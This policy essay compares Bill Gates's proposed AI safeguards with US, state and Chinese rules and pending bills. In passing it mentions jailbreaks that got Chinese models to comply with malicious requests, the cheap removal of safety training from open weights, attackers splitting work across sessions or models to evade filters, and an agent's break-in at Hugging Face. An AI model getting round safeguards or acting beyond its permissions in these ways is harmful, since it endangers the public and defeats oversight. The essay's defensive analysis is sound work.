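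Gates's case is therefore strong on monitoring, security and tests before release, which make up most of what he asked for on NBC. Trump's objection is much stronger against a long slowdown imposed only on American companies, which Gates did not ask for.

### What Chinese law requires

Gates's other reply to Trump was that China would want safeguards too, Bloomberg reported. China regulates AI more heavily than the United States does, although most of its rules don't concern the kind of safeguards Gates was discussing.

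Under the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), a company that offers the Chinese public a chatbot that could influence opinion must pass a security assessment and register with the authorities. By the end of 2024, 302 services had registered. Under an official standard from 2024, companies should test their models on at least 2,000 questions, and a model should refuse at least 95% of a separate set of questions that it shouldn't answer. In effect, China has required evaluation before release for three years, while the US government was still asking companies to take part voluntarily.

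The assessments mainly check for content that the Communist Party considers subversive, along with discrimination, commercial violations and breaches of privacy. A model that avoids discussing Tiananmen Square could pass even if it explains how to grow a virus. China's *AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* (2025) discusses loss of control and help with biological and chemical weapons, but it is guidance rather than law. The 2023 measures also exempt developers who don't serve the public in mainland China, so they may not cover a model that a company publishes for foreigners to download.

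Tests of Chinese models suggest that the rules have not produced strong protection against misuse. In *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* (2025), the US Commerce Department's testers used a common jailbreak on models from DeepSeek, a leading Chinese developer. DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models tested. The models in the evaluation are now old, and a US agency has some interest in making a Chinese rival look bad, but the difference is very large.

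Still, the Chinese government has good reasons to want better safeguards. An engineered virus released in Chicago would reach Shanghai, and anyone in China can download the same models as an American. China's leaders are also worried about AI in foreign hands. In September the minister of state security, Chen Yixin, wrote that it endangered national security and singled out Claude Mythos and an OpenAI model for their hacking abilities, as RTL Today reported. But Chen's fear of American hackers could just as easily lead Beijing to build its own cyber weapons faster, so a shared interest in preventing pandemics is a better basis for agreement.

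The Chinese rules also offer a rough test of Trump's argument. Chinese companies have stayed close behind the leaders despite compulsory reviews and limits on their access to the best American chips, though nobody knows how much closer they would be without the rules.

### Open-weight models from abroad

In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), the AI researcher Sebastian Raschka calculated from benchmark scores that on 3 December the best model with downloadable weights, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind. The gap can be wider for particular skills, and in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (2026), the research group Epoch AI put it at six to seven months for cybersecurity.

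Neither estimate measures how much models help with biology. Anthropic treats its September model, Claude Mythos 5.1, as having crossed its lower threshold for biological weapons. If the gap in biology is also three to seven months, a downloadable model will match Mythos 5.1 between December 2026 and April 2027.

Even if American law required every American company to check its customers, monitor their conversations and refuse dangerous requests, an attacker whom Claude turned away could download a Chinese model and run it unmonitored on a rented server. The model's built-in refusals would not stop the attacker for long. *BadLlama* (Gade, Lermen and colleagues, 2023) showed that removing the safety training from one of Meta's open-weight models cost less than $200. Once people have downloaded a model, nobody can recall the copies.

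In this case, the American law forces the attacker to use a model that is a few months older. That helps a lot when the newest models have just gained a dangerous ability that the downloadable ones lack, and very little once the downloadable ones have it too. The law delays attackers by a few months at a time, which governments could use to fix software, stockpile vaccines or strengthen DNA screening.

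Trump's approach has the same problem. His August framework appears to leave out open-weight models, so federal reviewers would not examine the Chinese releases that, according to Nolan, worry Washington most. Winning the race would only delay the danger. Even if the United States extended its lead to a year, a model as capable as today's best would eventually become available to everyone.

Regulating these models where they are developed would require China's cooperation. During President Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in late September, the two countries agreed to start a dialogue on AI, Reuters reported. Their officials had already met in Geneva for AI talks in May 2024, and that November Biden and Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. An agreement to test whether open-weight models provide help with pathogens before publishing them would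 be harder to reach because, unlike the nuclear commitment, it would burden companies. It would not, however, require either country to stop competing in AI.

### What the White House did next

Trump conceded nothing to Gates in public and, when a reporter asked about the warning, claimed that Gates had already reversed it. Trump had dinner with Amodei on the evening of the broadcast. *Trump Dined with the Anthropic CEO* (Goddard, 2026) quotes a Washington Post report that this was their first one-on-one meeting. A few hours before the dinner, Trump described his position on AI as "Let's go and let's win", according to *Let’s go and let’s win* (Constantin, 2026).

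Two days later, the heads of the leading companies went to the White House, where six firms signed a safety accord with the president. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* lists Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI among the signatories. The companies promised four layers of oversight, including internal controls, internal and external audits, and scrutiny by their boards. Basu (2026) summed up the terms in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

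The accord's promise of audits would fill a real gap if the companies kept it, because most of the safety frameworks that Stelling and colleagues examined in 2025 gave internal auditors no role. But the accord is voluntary, like the commitments Biden obtained in 2023. Open Magazine reported that the administration was considering whether to give it legal force. Vice President JD Vance sounded less inclined to do so, and praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*).

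On the same day, Trump signed an order to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", as the White House announced in *President Donald J. Trump Inaugurates The Era of Super Intelligence* (2026). Researchers normally reserve that term for AI that surpasses humans, so the change makes it harder to tell whether an official is talking about a future danger or ordinary software. The change may also have legal effects, because any later rule that used the term would apply to whatever its legal definition covered. Trump's science adviser had 60 days, until 28 November, to draft that definition, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*.

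In early October, Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, with Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent among its members (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). The force may have grown out of the small oversight committee Trump had suggested after the White House meeting. Like the June order, which gave the main decision to the NSA, it gave responsibility for AI policy to security officials and the president's closest colleagues.

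The Commerce Department's testing body has moved in the same direction. By November it had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), and the administration had asked its officials to report informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (2026). Closer ties to the president could give the testers more influence over companies, but could also make it harder for them to publish a result that embarrasses a company he likes or to clear a model from one he doesn't. Gates wants politicians to help decide on safeguards, but if the testers answer to a politician, a company's safety record may depend on its standing at the White House.

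The administration was therefore paying more attention to AI safety by the end of the year than in the summer, but it still relied on the companies' consent. Gates was still asking to see Trump on 11 October, so the two had evidently not met in the fortnight after the broadcast. In December he took his case to lawmakers instead. *My open letter to Congress about AI* urged them to make the subject their top priority.

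## What Gates wants the law to require, and the laws and bills that exist

In his letter of 4 December, Gates listed seven steps that he wants the new Congress to take in its first 100 days, which start in January. Fried (2026), in *Bill Gates wants new Congress to make AI a top priority*, called the letter a rare request for specific domestic laws from a man whose political work has mostly concerned global health. The letter gives some of the detail missing from his NBC interview, in which he asked for compulsory safeguards but said little about their form. He made other proposals only in the interview or in his August essay.

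Four of the seven steps deal mainly with government use of AI, jobs and children, rather than weapons or loss of control. Gates wants members of Congress to use AI in their work and to fund trials of AI in public services that keep human help available to people who need it. He proposes retraining workers, tracking job losses better and changing tax rules to favour hiring people over automation. He would also consider reserving some jobs, such as teaching, for humans. For children, he wants federal standards for AI companions (chatbots that act as a friend or partner), including age checks and a ban on designs meant to replace human relationships. *Bill Gates wants Congress to vet AI models and favour hiring people* (Stan, 2026) lists all seven steps in Gates's order.

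### Records of what people ask

Gates told NBC that authorities need records of how people use AI models. In such a system, an AI company would link each account to a customer and store the questions and answers for a fixed period. Software would search them for signs that somebody was preparing an attack, and trained staff would read whatever it flagged. The staff would report anything serious to the police, who could then get a warrant for the rest of the customer's records.

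The leading companies already do much of this, but each decides for itself how long to keep the records and when to call the police. In 2025 OpenAI normally erased a conversation within about 30 days of the user deleting it, so an investigator who learned of a plot two months after the deletion might not have found the conversation.

Records are most useful when each request looks harmless. The weapons developers in Yemen hid their purpose by spreading their work over many sessions, and a filter that checks one question at a time can't detect that pattern. Records would also help after an attack, because investigators could check what the attacker had learned and whether anyone else had asked for the same things.

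Neither Fried's summary of the December letter nor The News International's *Bill Gates sets out seven priorities for AI policy in US* (2026) lists usage records among the demands. Usage records are the most intrusive part of what Gates has proposed, so he may have thought them harder to get through Congress. But misuse is the danger he puts first, and his other proposals would give the authorities much less information about what a particular customer is doing.

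### What a kill switch can and can't do

A developer's kill switch would probably be a set of controls rather than a single button. If the model runs on the developer's own servers, staff can close an account, cancel the passwords that let an agent into other systems, turn off an ability such as web browsing, or stop every copy of the model from answering. A government kill switch would add a legal order requiring the company to use one of these controls.

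Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, have introduced an AI Kill Switch Act in the House of Representatives. A supporter quoted in *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill*, from Lieu's office, says no law guarantees that the companies building the most powerful AI systems can shut them down. Senator John Kennedy, a Republican, was preparing his own kill switch bill in September. According to Stanciuc's *Sen. John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* (2026), senators did not expect his bill or two rival AI proposals to move soon.

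Gates says a kill switch is not enough, because somebody has to know when to use it. Suppose a man spends a week getting a model to correct his plan for growing a virus, and prints the answers. If the company discovers this a month later and shuts the model down, he still has the printout. A shutdown would also cut off every hospital and business that uses the model, so executives and officials will hesitate to order one on weak evidence.

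A kill switch works better against an agent that has gone too far on its own, since stopping the model stops the harm, but no kill switch works on a model people have already downloaded. People also have to understand what the agent is doing, and OpenAI's managers did not before the break-in at Hugging Face. Lieu and Moran seem to accept this, because their bill would also require developers to report incidents and preserve the technical records that investigators need.

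### Checks before release

Gates wants the law to require companies to share their safety evaluations with the government before they release their most advanced models. The News International reports that the evaluations would cover biology, cyberattacks and loss of control. Federal regulators would be able to enforce restrictions, which they cannot do under the current voluntary agreements. If the results looked alarming, a regulator might order stronger filters or limit a model to vetted laboratories.

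Anthropic concluded from its own evaluations that Claude Mythos 5.1 did not reach the company's higher threshold for biological weapons. A regulator who received those results could dispute the conclusion, but would still depend on Anthropic's choice of tests unless the law also let officials run their own.

Gates would also ban companies from releasing sufficiently powerful models in forms that let people remove the safeguards. This would mainly affect open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. The ban is his only proposal that directly addresses the danger he described in January, a group designing a weapon with open-source AI. It would not stop such a group from using a model released abroad.

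### Incident reports

The letter also includes standard reports of serious incidents. A common format is useful because a company may see only part of an attack. An attacker could ask one chatbot how to grow a virus, another how to buy equipment discreetly and a third when a railway station is busiest. Each company might close an account and do nothing more, while an office that received all three reports could connect them. The questions about chikungunya that Claude refused to answer went to a competitor's model in much the same way.

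Gates's last step is to strengthen defences, which would help even if all these checks failed. It includes an early warning system that uses AI, and incentives to replace vulnerable human-written code with more secure AI-written code. At an Axios event just before the letter came out, he said he expected significant cyberattacks to make headlines every week in the coming years.

### National and international bodies

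Gates wants a central body in the executive branch that can direct AI policy across federal agencies. In *AI and the crucial decisions that lie ahead, according to Bill Gates*, a set of extracts from his August essay, Gates (2026) argues that existing departments can't manage alone. A labour ministry may understand the job market but not the safety risks, and a business regulator may understand market power but not how AI affects children. He notes that the attacks of 11 September 2001 led the US government to carry out its largest reorganisation since the Second World War to improve national security, and he expects AI to require much more.

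After a biological attack, the FBI would look for the attacker, health officials would look for infected people, and testers in the Commerce Department would know most about the AI model. A central body could make them share what they knew. It would also need clear legal rules to prevent political favouritism.

Gates's essay also calls for an international organisation. The Washington Examiner's *Bill Gates calls for creation of global body* quotes his reason, which is that countries with good institutions of their own "will still be exposed to risks that cross borders". Jeffrey Dastin reported for Reuters that Gates wants the organisation to draw on nuclear inspections, aviation rules and the agreements that protect the ozone layer.

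Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency visit nuclear sites to check that no material has gone missing. Governments agree on common aviation standards through a United Nations agency and enforce them at home. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 set a timetable for phasing out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, and restricted trade in them with countries that refused to join.

Inspection would be the hardest part to reproduce. Uranium is scarce and easy to detect, but a thief can copy a model's weights and leave the original in place. Inspectors might do better to monitor the large data centres where companies train frontier models. Gates accepts that building such an organisation will take years and require some cooperation between the United States and China. In December he made a more modest request, for progress on cyber and biological risks by the time Trump hosts the G7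 summit in 2027.

### State laws and federal bills

Three states already require some of these safeguards. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, report serious incidents and protect whistleblowers. Developers write their own frameworks, but the state can fine them for not following them. New York's RAISE Act has similar requirements and a shorter deadline for reporting incidents, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois went further with SB 315, which Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers.

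None of these laws lets officials stop a release, but three federal proposals would. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and the draft SAFE AI Act from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system of evaluations and give the government power to block dangerous models.

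| Law or bill | Who is covered | Who tests or checks | Power to block release | Incident reports | Penalties | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Developers of models trained with over 10^26 operations; most duties apply above $500 million in annual revenue | The company | None | 15 days; 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent risk to life | Up to $1 million per violation | In force since January 2026 |
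| New York RAISE Act | Frontier developers with over $500 million in annual revenue | The company | None | 72 hours | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million for later violations | Takes effect 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Large frontier developers | The company, plus independent auditors from 2028 | None | Required | Capped, as in the other states | Takes effect at the start of 2027 |
| FRONTIER Act | July version: over 10^26 operations, with extra duties for large developers | Independent organisations | Yes, but with no binding federal safety standards | Required in the July version | An earlier draft allowed $1 million per violation per day | Bill revised by its Democratic sponsor |
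| MONITOR Act | Advanced models | Independent organisations | Yes; each model needs approval | Hashim and colleagues describe none | The regulator can refuse approval | Introduced 3 December 2026 |
| SAFE AI Act | Frontier models | Government evaluators inside companies | Yes, with binding federal standards | Required | Civil penalties, plus liability for some harm to third parties | Discussion draft with one Republican backer |

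Of the three federal proposals, the SAFE AI Act comes closest to what Gates asked for. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), Jacobs argues for it much as Gates did in his interview, saying "No industry gets to police itself." Its evaluators would test models before companies use them internally as well as before release, so it could catch failures like the Hugging Face break-in earlier. It would also let the regulator limit how fast a company's models improve, which Gates did not request on NBC, though in December he endorsed Amodei's essay on pacing. Most of its measures would take 18 months to come into effect.

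The MONITOR Act would require each advanced model to be approved before release, as new drugs are. The FRONTIER Act is less prescriptive. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace* calls the July version "a visibility bill at heart" because it relied mainly on published reports, audits and incident reports, though it also contained an emergency power.

Penalties may deter a rich company less than their size suggests. IAPP's *A bipartisan blockbuster bill on AI*, an analysis from an association of privacy professionals, says that the state laws cap liability at between $1 million and $3 million, while a federal draft from June would have allowed $1 million per violation per day. A company with $50 billion in annual revenue takes in $1 million about every ten minutes. Under the federal draft, a violation lasting 60 days would cost it $60 million, or about ten and a half hours of revenue. The power to block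 a release would deter the company much more, since a delay of weeks could cost it billions.

Congress has changed course on state AI laws. The June draft, the Great American AI Act, might have overridden the laws in all three states (DLA Piper, *Unpacking the Great American AI Act*, 2026). In September, Senate negotiators were considering a draft that would have let the federal government block unsafe models but overridden state AI laws (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026). None of the three December proposals overrides stronger state laws. California's decisions therefore still matter, and Ziosi expects how the state carries out SB 53 to affect AI governance well beyond it (*Trust but Verify*, 2026).

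Any of these proposals will have trouble becoming law. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) found that none of the bills had reached the House floor by mid-September. Unfinished bills expire when the present Congress ends on 3 January, so their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. Democrats will then control Congress, but Trump can veto a bill, and overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in both chambers.

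### A worked case

Suppose that on 1 February 2027 a developer discovers that its new model helped a customer try to make and release a dangerous virus. The developer is large enough for all three state laws to cover it. The attempt failed, nobody is ill, and the customer is still free.

In California, the company might not have to tell anyone. SB 53 requires reports of "critical safety incidents", which it defines as actual harm from a catastrophic risk, injuries caused by stolen model weights or loss of control, and certain cases of a model deceiving its developer. A failed attack that hurt nobody doesn't clearly fit any of these. New York's law uses the same term, so it may have the same gap.

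If the virus had made people ill, the deadlines would probably apply. If there was still an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the company would have to tell the police or another suitable authority by 2 February (day 1). It would also have to report to New York by 4 February (day 3) and to California's Office of Emergency Services by 16 February (day 15). Illinois also requires incident reports, but its first compulsory audits would come the following year, too late to affect how the company handled this case.

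No federal law would require a report. If Congress had passed the FRONTIER Act or the SAFE AI Act and its reporting rules were in force, the company would have to inform federal officials, but the sponsors' public summaries do not say how many days it would have. The July text of *The FRONTIER Act* (Office of Rep. Trahan, 2026) defines a catastrophic risk much as California does, as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. A failed attack would count only if the law required reports of dangers as well as harm.

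The SAFE AI Act's timing is another problem, because the commerce secretary could issue emergency halting orders almost immediately after it passed, while most other measures would start 18 months later. If incident reporting is among the delayed measures, the secretary could order a company to stop a dangerous model before companies had to report one. Under the MONITOR Act, the regulator could at least have rejected the model before the customer used it.

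Gates's plan would also change what happened before 1 February. Officials would have seen the model's biological test results, and the company couldn't have released the model's weights for download. Once the company discovered the attempt, it would have records of the customer's questions, and the police could check whether the customer had helpers. A standard report would go to a regulator that could order new restrictions, and the central body could alert health agencies and companies that sell synthetic DNA.

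A responsible company would probably call the FBI on the first day even without a law. Anthropic notified the authorities about the Chinese espionage campaign though it had no legal duty to. But a law is needed for companies that are reluctant to report. Gates has not said how quickly they should have to report or whether failed attempts should count. Aviation offers a good precedent, because American aircraft operators must immediately notify accident investigators of certain serious incidents, such as a flight control failure, even if nobody was hurt. An AI law could similarly require companies to call the police within 24 hours of discovering a serious attempt and file a full report later.

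### Privacy

People tell chatbots about their illnesses, marriages and debts, so compulsory records of these conversations would create a store of secrets that hackers, or an unscrupulous government, would want. Monitoring would also flag many innocent people. Suppose a billion people use chatbots and 1,000 of them are planning an attack. A monitor that catches 99% of the attackers and wrongly flags one innocent person in 1,000 would flag 990 attackers and about a million innocent people. Staff would have to read about 1,000 people's conversations for each attacker they found.

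The results improve if the monitor looks only at requests about dangerous pathogens. If a million people make such requests, including all the attackers, the same error rates produce about 1,000 false alarms and 990 correct ones. The true results would be worse, because legitimate biologists are harder than ordinary users to distinguish from attackers, but a narrow search would still expose far fewer people.

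The Constitution may also limit what Congress can order. American platforms must report child sexual abuse material they find, but federal law doesn't require them to look for it. If it did, courts might treat the companies as agents of the government, whose searches generally need a warrant. A law requiring companies to monitor chatbots could face the same challenge. In 2014, the EU's highest court struck down a law that made telephone companies store records of everyone's calls for at least six months. Gates's proposal would be easier to defend if companies kept the records for a limited time and police needed a warrant to read them.

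### Expertise and thresholds

Governments have few people who can judge a frontier model, and the science of testing is young. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) comments on a federal framework that OpenAI proposed. It warns that the framework's most important requirements, including evaluations of severe risks and outside audits, depend on methods that don't yet exist. The uplift trials support this warning. Experts still disagree about how a high score on a virology test relates to the risk of an attack, so a regulator who required such a test might block a harmless model or approve a dangerous one.

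This supports writing flexible rules and paying for better tests more than it supports leaving the decision to companies, which have the same immature methods and a product to sell. The SAFE AI Act would give officials experience by placing evaluators inside the companies. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission similarly stations inspectors at nuclear power plants, and limits how long each can stay at one plant so that they don't grow too close to its staff.

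Lawmakers also have to decide which models to cover. California sets its threshold at 10^26 operations used in training, which would take a computer doing a trillion operations a second about three million years. This threshold is easy to check and spares small companies, but it doesn't measure danger. Developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computation, and biological design tools usually need far less than chatbots. Biden's 2023 order set a threshold a thousand times lower than its general one for models trained mainly on biological data.

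The July version of the FRONTIER Act also used financial thresholds. It required a developer to publish a safety framework and pay for an annual audit if the developer had $50 million in revenue and had spent $1 billion on AI development over three years. According to a statement in *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, from Rep. Obernolte's office, this spares smaller innovators unnecessary red tape. But a well-funded laboratory that sells nothing could build a dangerous model without meeting the revenue threshold. A sensible compromise would use computation or spending to decide which developers must test their models, and the test results to decide which restrictions apply.

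### Open research

Gates's ban on removable safeguards would restrict research that depends on open-weight models. Academics can study these models' inner workings without a company's permission, and a hospital can run one without sending patients' records to anyone else. OpenAI's *AI policy window* argues that open models can help with cybersecurity and that most don't compete at the frontier. It says frontier safety rules should not become "open-weights policy by another name".

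Gates's proposal is such a policy for "sufficiently powerful" models, and how many models it would ban depends on what that phrase means. If it covers only models that could significantly help someone make a biological weapon, most of today's open models would probably remain legal. But the number of banned models would grow quickly, because downloadable models are only months behind the best closed ones.

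Developers may be able to make open models safer by leaving the most dangerous material out of their training data. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed text related to biological threats from the training data of fairly small models. The models remained poor at the subject even after extensive attempts to retrain them, and lost little of their general ability. They could still use dangerous information supplied in a question, so the method would not stop a well-informed attacker. But a law that banned removable safeguards, rather than all open weights, would give developers a reason to improve the method.

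### Whether large firms would write the rules

OpenAI wants safety requirements to apply only to "the handful of well-resourced laboratories" that build the most capable systems. Such a law would pose little threat to small firms. The more realistic danger is that large firms will persuade Congress to pass a weak law, which would make a stronger one harder to pass.

Anthropic has already shown how this could happen. In October Politico published a draft bill that the company had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, judged it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and argued that the bill might even make it legally harder to stop the release of a dangerous model. If Hashim is right, Anthropic was trying to limit the regulator's powers, although it has done more than any other company to support regulation.

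Some readers may be suspicious of Gates's plan because his letter endorses the recent essays by Amodei and by Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI. But he wrote in August that AI companies should not lead the search for solutions, and that a democratic process should settle them. In a September letter to Senate leaders, ARI (2026) and other campaign groups proposed a useful test: the government, not the companies, should set binding standards, and independent auditors should check them. The SAFE AI Act meets the requirement for binding standards, but the FRONTIER Act sets none.

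### Oren Etzioni's criticism

Oren Etzioni, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, told ABC News in August that Gates had "the diagnosis right, but the prescription wrong, at least in some places". Most of his criticism in *Bill Gates diagnoses problems with AI, but an expert questions his prescription* (Hutchinson, 2026) concerns a proposal in the August essay to tax AI tokens, the small units of text by which companies measure and charge for AI use. Etzioni compared this to taxing keystrokes on a typewriter, because a token tax measures effort rather than lost jobs. He also feared that taxing American tokens would push customers towards Chinese models. These are strong objections to the tax, but they have little bearing on safety tests or incident reports.

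His other objection does concern safety. Etzioni thinks the United States needs better policies from its existing agencies rather than new agencies, and he noted that Gates himself had written, "We do not have the luxury of moving slowly." The reorganisation Gates cites supports Etzioni. The Department of Homeland Security opened about a year and a half after the September 11 attacks, then spent years combining the 22 agencies it had absorbed. The federal bills would avoid some of that delay by putting the new regulator in the Commerce Department, which already employs people who test frontier models. Those testers could begin compulsory evaluations while Congress debates Gates's central body.
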